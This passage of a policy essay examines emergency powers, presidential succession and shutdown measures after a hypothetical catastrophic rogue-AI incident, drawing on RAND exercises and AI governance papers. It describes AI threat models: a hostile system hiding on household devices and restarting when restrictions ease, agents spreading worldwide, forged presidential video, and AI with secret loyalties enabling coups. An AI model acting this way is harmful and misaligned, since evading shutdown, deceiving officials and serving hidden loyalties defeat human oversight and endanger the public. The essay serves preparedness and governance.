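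In addition to history, Frazier has used the approach of the New Haven School of jurisprudence to study the provisions with AI in mind. The school draws on many disciplines and asks which interpretation would best serve the community's goals. This approach could support a broader reading, since the provisions exist to keep government running and that need is the same whoever disables the legislature. But Frazier noted that a broad reading could let legislators call a minor threat an emergency when that suited them, or refuse to act after a real disaster. He urged states to define the terms now or repeal the provisions.

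### What response plans assume a government can do

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, found that no US federal plan covers an AI system crossing a dangerous capability threshold. Researchers have proposed responses, most of which assume very large powers.

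Gruetzemacher sorts the possible measures into three classes. Class 0 measures affect a single facility at most. Class 1 measures shut down parts of the network and groups of data centers. Class 2 measures shut down power and production over wide areas and could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. For accidents, the paper recommends automatic "circuit breakers" like the ones that halt stock trading. Against a hostile system, officials would escalate in steps, each requiring approval from a higher authority. Class 2 measures would require approval from the highest political authority.

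The paper also suggests that operators who cannot reach anyone in charge may need instructions to shut systems down by default. Such an instruction would go further than a PEAD, which has no effect until a president signs it.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Michael Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might be able to take worldwide without anyone's agreement: an internet shutdown, specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system, and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space. He judged all three unreliable. The internet has too many redundant connections for a shutdown to be fully effective, and the AI tools are speculative. Strong pulses over the whole contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and a pulse over another country would look like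 the start of a nuclear war.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly. If the company involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to seek a court order. Even with an order, cutting the power might not shut the system down, because data centers that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power.

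A bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the leading AI companies to build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). In late November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* described three proposals in California and Congress for emergency shutdowns. None had become law, and their triggers were undefined.

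The executive branch has already used an older law similarly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export license before any foreign national could use two of its models. The company could not check its users' nationality in the roughly 90 minutes it had to comply, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department withdrew the order almost 20 days later but reserved the right to reimpose it, without defining when it would, according to Spencer Fane. The episode suggests that a president facing an AI emergency might stretch an existing statute before turning to a secret order.

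### A disputed attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in the spring of 2025 on a crisis less obvious than a nuclear strike. Participants, who included current and former officials, played members of the National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water systems and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

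The participants favored incompatible responses depending on who had attacked. If it was China, they favored treating the attack as an act of war and moving to deter China around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. While they were unsure, they could agree only on steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centers.

The exercises did not test the law, but the official explanation would also affect which powers a president could claim.

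| Official explanation | What it would help a president justify |
|---|---|
| A foreign government attacked | Detaining its citizens, taking over cables, perhaps suspending habeas corpus |
| Americans used AI against the government | Using troops at home, perhaps suspending habeas corpus because of a rebellion |
| Terrorists attacked | Criminal arrests, and military detention if Congress has authorized force |
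| An AI system acted on its own | Directing supplies and perhaps closing radio stations, but hardly any detention |

A president who wanted broad powers over people would therefore have a reason to blame people for the catastrophe. Most of the evidence would be computer records, which few specialists could interpret and a hostile AI system might have altered.

Officials would also have to decide when an incident had become an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for this in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). That leaves room for disagreement, as it did with the June export order, when more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat behind the order overstated. Frazier warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that growing fears about AI could normalize emergency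 powers before any emergency happens.

### Orders that nobody can trust

Participants in one of the RAND exercises pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need another way to communicate. An AI system could also imitate a president's voice and face, so people might see a convincing video of the acting president resigning and then another in which she denied it.

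Officials who are good at spotting forged orders might still obey many of them if forgeries far outnumber genuine orders. Suppose a county official accepts 95 percent of genuine orders and rejects 95 percent of forged ones, and an adversary sends 19 forgeries for every genuine order. Of every 400 orders, 20 are genuine, and the official accepts 19 of them. The official also accepts 19 of the 380 forgeries, so half of the orders the county obeys are fake. A second check of the same quality, if it were independent of the first, would cut the accepted forgeries to about one and still let through about 18 of the genuine orders.

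The code words of Plan D-Minus were a check of this kind. They depended on sealed envelopes, which an AI system cannot read unless someone has typed or scanned the contents.

Officials could also demand less proof for orders that would do limited harm if forged. One check could be enough for a county to release grain, but orders to arrest people, open fire or reconnect a network should need at least two, because a forgery could do enormous harm. This would let food move while officials were still working out who was president.

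### An enemy that may still be there

Nobody may be able to tell whether a hostile AI system is gone, whereas victory in a war is usually visible. Gruetzemacher describes how such a system could hide pieces of itself on household devices, along with a small program that monitored the news and would restart the system when reports showed that officials were relaxing their restrictions. The surest protection would be to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the hardware. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Brian Jackson (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent even without such a catastrophe.

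An order that lasts "until the threat has ended" could last forever, and the people testing for the threat would depend on it for their power.

A lasting danger doesn't require lasting emergency rule. Governments deal with permanent dangers, such as contagious disease, through ordinary laws. A country could keep its networks disconnected for ten years under a law that an elected legislature had passed and could repeal, and it could hold elections with paper ballots. Rule by one person is justified only while the legislature can't meet, and the legislature will usually be able to meet again long before the danger ends.

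### Ruling with fewer people

Every earlier emergency government needed many people to obey it. FBI agents had to make arrests, clerks had to issue ration cards, and South Korean soldiers could hesitate outside their parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove the protection this dependence provides. They worry, among other things, that senior officials could gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking, and use it to build up power until they could stage a coup.

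In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson described three ways a small group could seize power using AI. Plotters could take over an existing military, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on them. Developers could also have given an AI system secret loyalties, so the leaders of a refuge might not control the AI they relied on.

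Nobody has carried out such a coup, and conditions in a refuge would make one harder in some ways. A bunker's computers need fuel and spare parts, and software cannot harvest crops. Without large numbers of working robots, the leaders would still depend on farmers, drivers and guards. They would depend on these workers less if they rebuilt factories and power stations around machines that only they controlled.

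They would also have a defensible reason to keep a powerful system. Vermeer suggests using a "hunter/killer" AI against a rogue one, and Gruetzemacher points out that it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. Neither paper considers what else the owners could do with such a system, which might be the only advanced AI still running after a general shutdown.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, shared access to the most capable AI systems, and several independent suppliers for critical government uses. These measures would have to be in place before the catastrophe, because a sealed refuge with one AI system would have no outside auditors or second supplier.

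### One successor over two years

The following case is invented. In March 2031, AI agents wreck power and water systems across the country, and officials cut the networks to stop them. The energy secretary reaches a government bunker with 300 people, most of them soldiers, technicians and civil servants. The bunker has its own generators and an AI system with no outside connection. The secretary cannot contact anyone ahead of her in the line of succession, so she takes the oath as acting president.

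**After one day**, her authority comes from the Presidential Succession Act, provided that everyone ahead of her is dead or unable to serve. The act does not specify whether being out of contact counts as inability, but someone has to take charge. Nearly everyone can refuse her orders, from the soldiers beside her to utility crews and governors hundreds of miles away. A recovered president or vice president could reappear and end her rule. People outside may hear a voice on the radio but cannot tell whether it is hers. She has a good case for keeping the networks off and releasing food, but almost none for detaining anyone.

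After two months, the treasury secretary is broadcasting from Denver that he is alive and should be acting president instead of the cabinet officer now serving, who is lower in the line of succession. Under the Presidential Succession Act, he cannot displace her just by recovering from an inability, but the act does not settle whether being out of contact is an inability. She keeps the office if it is, but never lawfully held it if it isn't. Sixty representatives have also gathered in Kansas City and elected a Speaker, who could displace her if their meeting counts as the House.

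She replies that the broadcasts may be forgeries by the AI. She could be right, but a usurper would give the same answer. People can now drive to Denver and Kansas City, so she could send officers who know the treasury secretary personally, and the representatives could send a delegation to her. If she refuses both to send officers and to receive a delegation, her doubts are no longer a good excuse.

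The National Guard and governors who control grain can still refuse her. Refusal by people inside the bunker matters less than it did, because the AI system now plans the rations and pilots the drones that guard two food depots. People outside can learn a lot about their own region from travelers, but not how much food the bunker holds.

**After two years**, her legal claim has run out. The Succession Act lets a cabinet officer act as president only until the current presidential term expires, and the Constitution ended that term on January 20, 2033. She cannot qualify again as energy secretary, because taking the presidential oath counts as resigning from the cabinet. Every representative's term ended on January 3 of that year, so if the states have held no elections, there is no House either, and nobody in the bunker or in Kansas City has a mandate from voters.

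What happens next depends mainly on whose work she needs. If farmers still grow the food and soldiers still guard it, they can force her to hold an election by refusing to work. If machines guard the depots and run the rebuilt power stations, perhaps thirty technicians could stop her, and she would know all their names. She says the hostile AI is still hidden in the country's old devices, and only her technicians have the equipment to check.

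### The danger of having no government

Fear of a ruler like her could lead people to reject any central authority, which could cost even more lives. Straight Arrow News published a warning that a catastrophe would be worse if it left "chaos, and uncertainty on who would be in charge".

Divided authority would be especially dangerous against an AI system, because a containment failure in one place can endanger everywhere else. If 49 governors keep their networks off and one turns them back on, the system may be able to spread again, and the other states may have shut down for nothing. Two rival presidents might also follow the incompatible policies that came up in the RAND exercises. One could ask China for help while the other prepared to fight it, and Chinese leaders would not know whose messages to believe.

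Delay alone can kill people. In the cut-off region of 500,000 people from the earlier rationing example, the shops would be empty after about 13 days. If two claimants argued until day 20 over who could open the warehouses, people would go a week with almost no food. Most healthy adults would survive that, but many infants, sick people and old people might not, and armed groups would probably try to seize the warehouses before the argument ended.

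Both the collapse of a government and its unchecked power can lead to mass death. After Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, rival militias looted food and blocked aid, and famine and disease killed roughly 200,000 people, or about 3 percent of the population. In China between 1959 and 1961, a government in firm control took grain from starving villages, partly because local officials were afraid to report bad harvests. Estimates of the deaths run from about 15 million to 45 million, or 2 to 7 percent of the population. Neither famine followed an attack, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that survivors need someone who can deliver food and the freedom to say when it hasn't arrived.

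The balance between the two dangers changes with time. In the first weeks, a successor with a doubtful claim is probably better than none, as long as she can be replaced. After a year or two, local governments will have learned to feed people, and an unchecked ruler will have had time to become very hard to remove.

### Rules that could be set in advance

Governments could prepare for both dangers before a catastrophe. Writers on AI emergencies have barely discussed the measures below, apart from the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose, so the case for these measures rests mainly on reasoning and the history of emergency rule.

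If the trigger for emergency powers were published, everyone would know when those powers begin. The trigger should depend on the damage rather than on who caused it, because the attacker may be unknown. For example, the powers might start when most homes in ten states have had no electricity for three days and neither chamber of Congress can meet. Ordinary people could check much of that. But an adversary could also read the trigger and cause the blackout deliberately, or keep the damage just below the limit. Requiring that Congress be unable to meet would reduce the risk of abuse, though a president might then be tempted to keep Congress from meeting. Current proposals are much less detailed. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier finds it unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

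Emergency powers with a fixed expiry date end without a vote, but a shutdown order might expire while the AI was still dangerous, and someone might reconnect the network. The law could therefore end some powers sooner than others. For example, powers to detain people or take their property might expire after 60 days, while limits on networks and data centers might last a year. A ruler with enough guns or machines could ignore both dates, but the soldiers and officials she depends on would all know when her orders stopped being lawful, which would make it easier for them to refuse together.

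Separate sites would prevent one group from controlling all the food, weapons and AI. They could also produce rival governments, so the rule for when sites may act matters as much as the number of sites. Suppose each site has an 80 percent chance of surviving and an independent 10 percent chance of being controlled by someone who wants to rule without limits.

| Who can issue a major order | Chance that enough sites survive | Chance that would-be dictators control enough sites |
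|---|---|---|
| The only site | 80% | 10% |
| Any one of three sites | 99% | 27% |
| Two of three sites together | 90% | 3% |
| All three sites together | 51% | 0.1% |

These figures are illustrative, but the two-of-three rule does well under many others. The rule depends on the sites failing independently. One attack could disable three bunkers that run the same software or three copies of the same AI model, which is another reason to use different suppliers. The sites would also need to communicate without the networks under attack, for example by courier or by simple radio with printed codes.

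Legislators in the refuge would give a successor someone to answer to. The United States, like West Germany, once had bunker space for legislators. It kept that space under a West Virginia hotel until a journalist exposed it in 1992. Legislators who shared the energy secretary's bunker would depend on her for food and protection, so they would be more independent at another site. Because of the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling, giving such a small group a binding veto would probably take a constitutional amendment. Without an amendment, the legislators could still serve as witnesses and tell people outside what they had seen.

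A list of successors that officials can check offline would help to settle who is president. Each county could keep a sealed paper copy with photographs, signatures and single-use codes. Every county would need different codes, or a single dishonest clerk could forge orders to all the others. Someone would also have to replace the lists whenever the cabinet changed, which Eisenhower's planners failed to do with his letters. If the energy secretary claimed the presidency, even a current list could prove only her identity, not whether the vice president was dead or whether the secretary was being coerced.

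Preserved records would let later courts and legislators judge what officials did. Digital files alone would be poor evidence after an AI catastrophe, because a defendant could claim that the AI had forged them. Officials should print each order on the day they issue it and store copies at several sites. They should also give receipts for property they take and send each prisoner's family a dated notice of the arrest.

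Records deter abuse only if rulers expect to face a court one day, but that expectation also gives them a reason to stay in power. Congress could weaken that motive by promising leniency in advance to officials who kept honest records and gave up their powers on the printed date. Some victims would then never see anyone punished, though they might be released from detention sooner.
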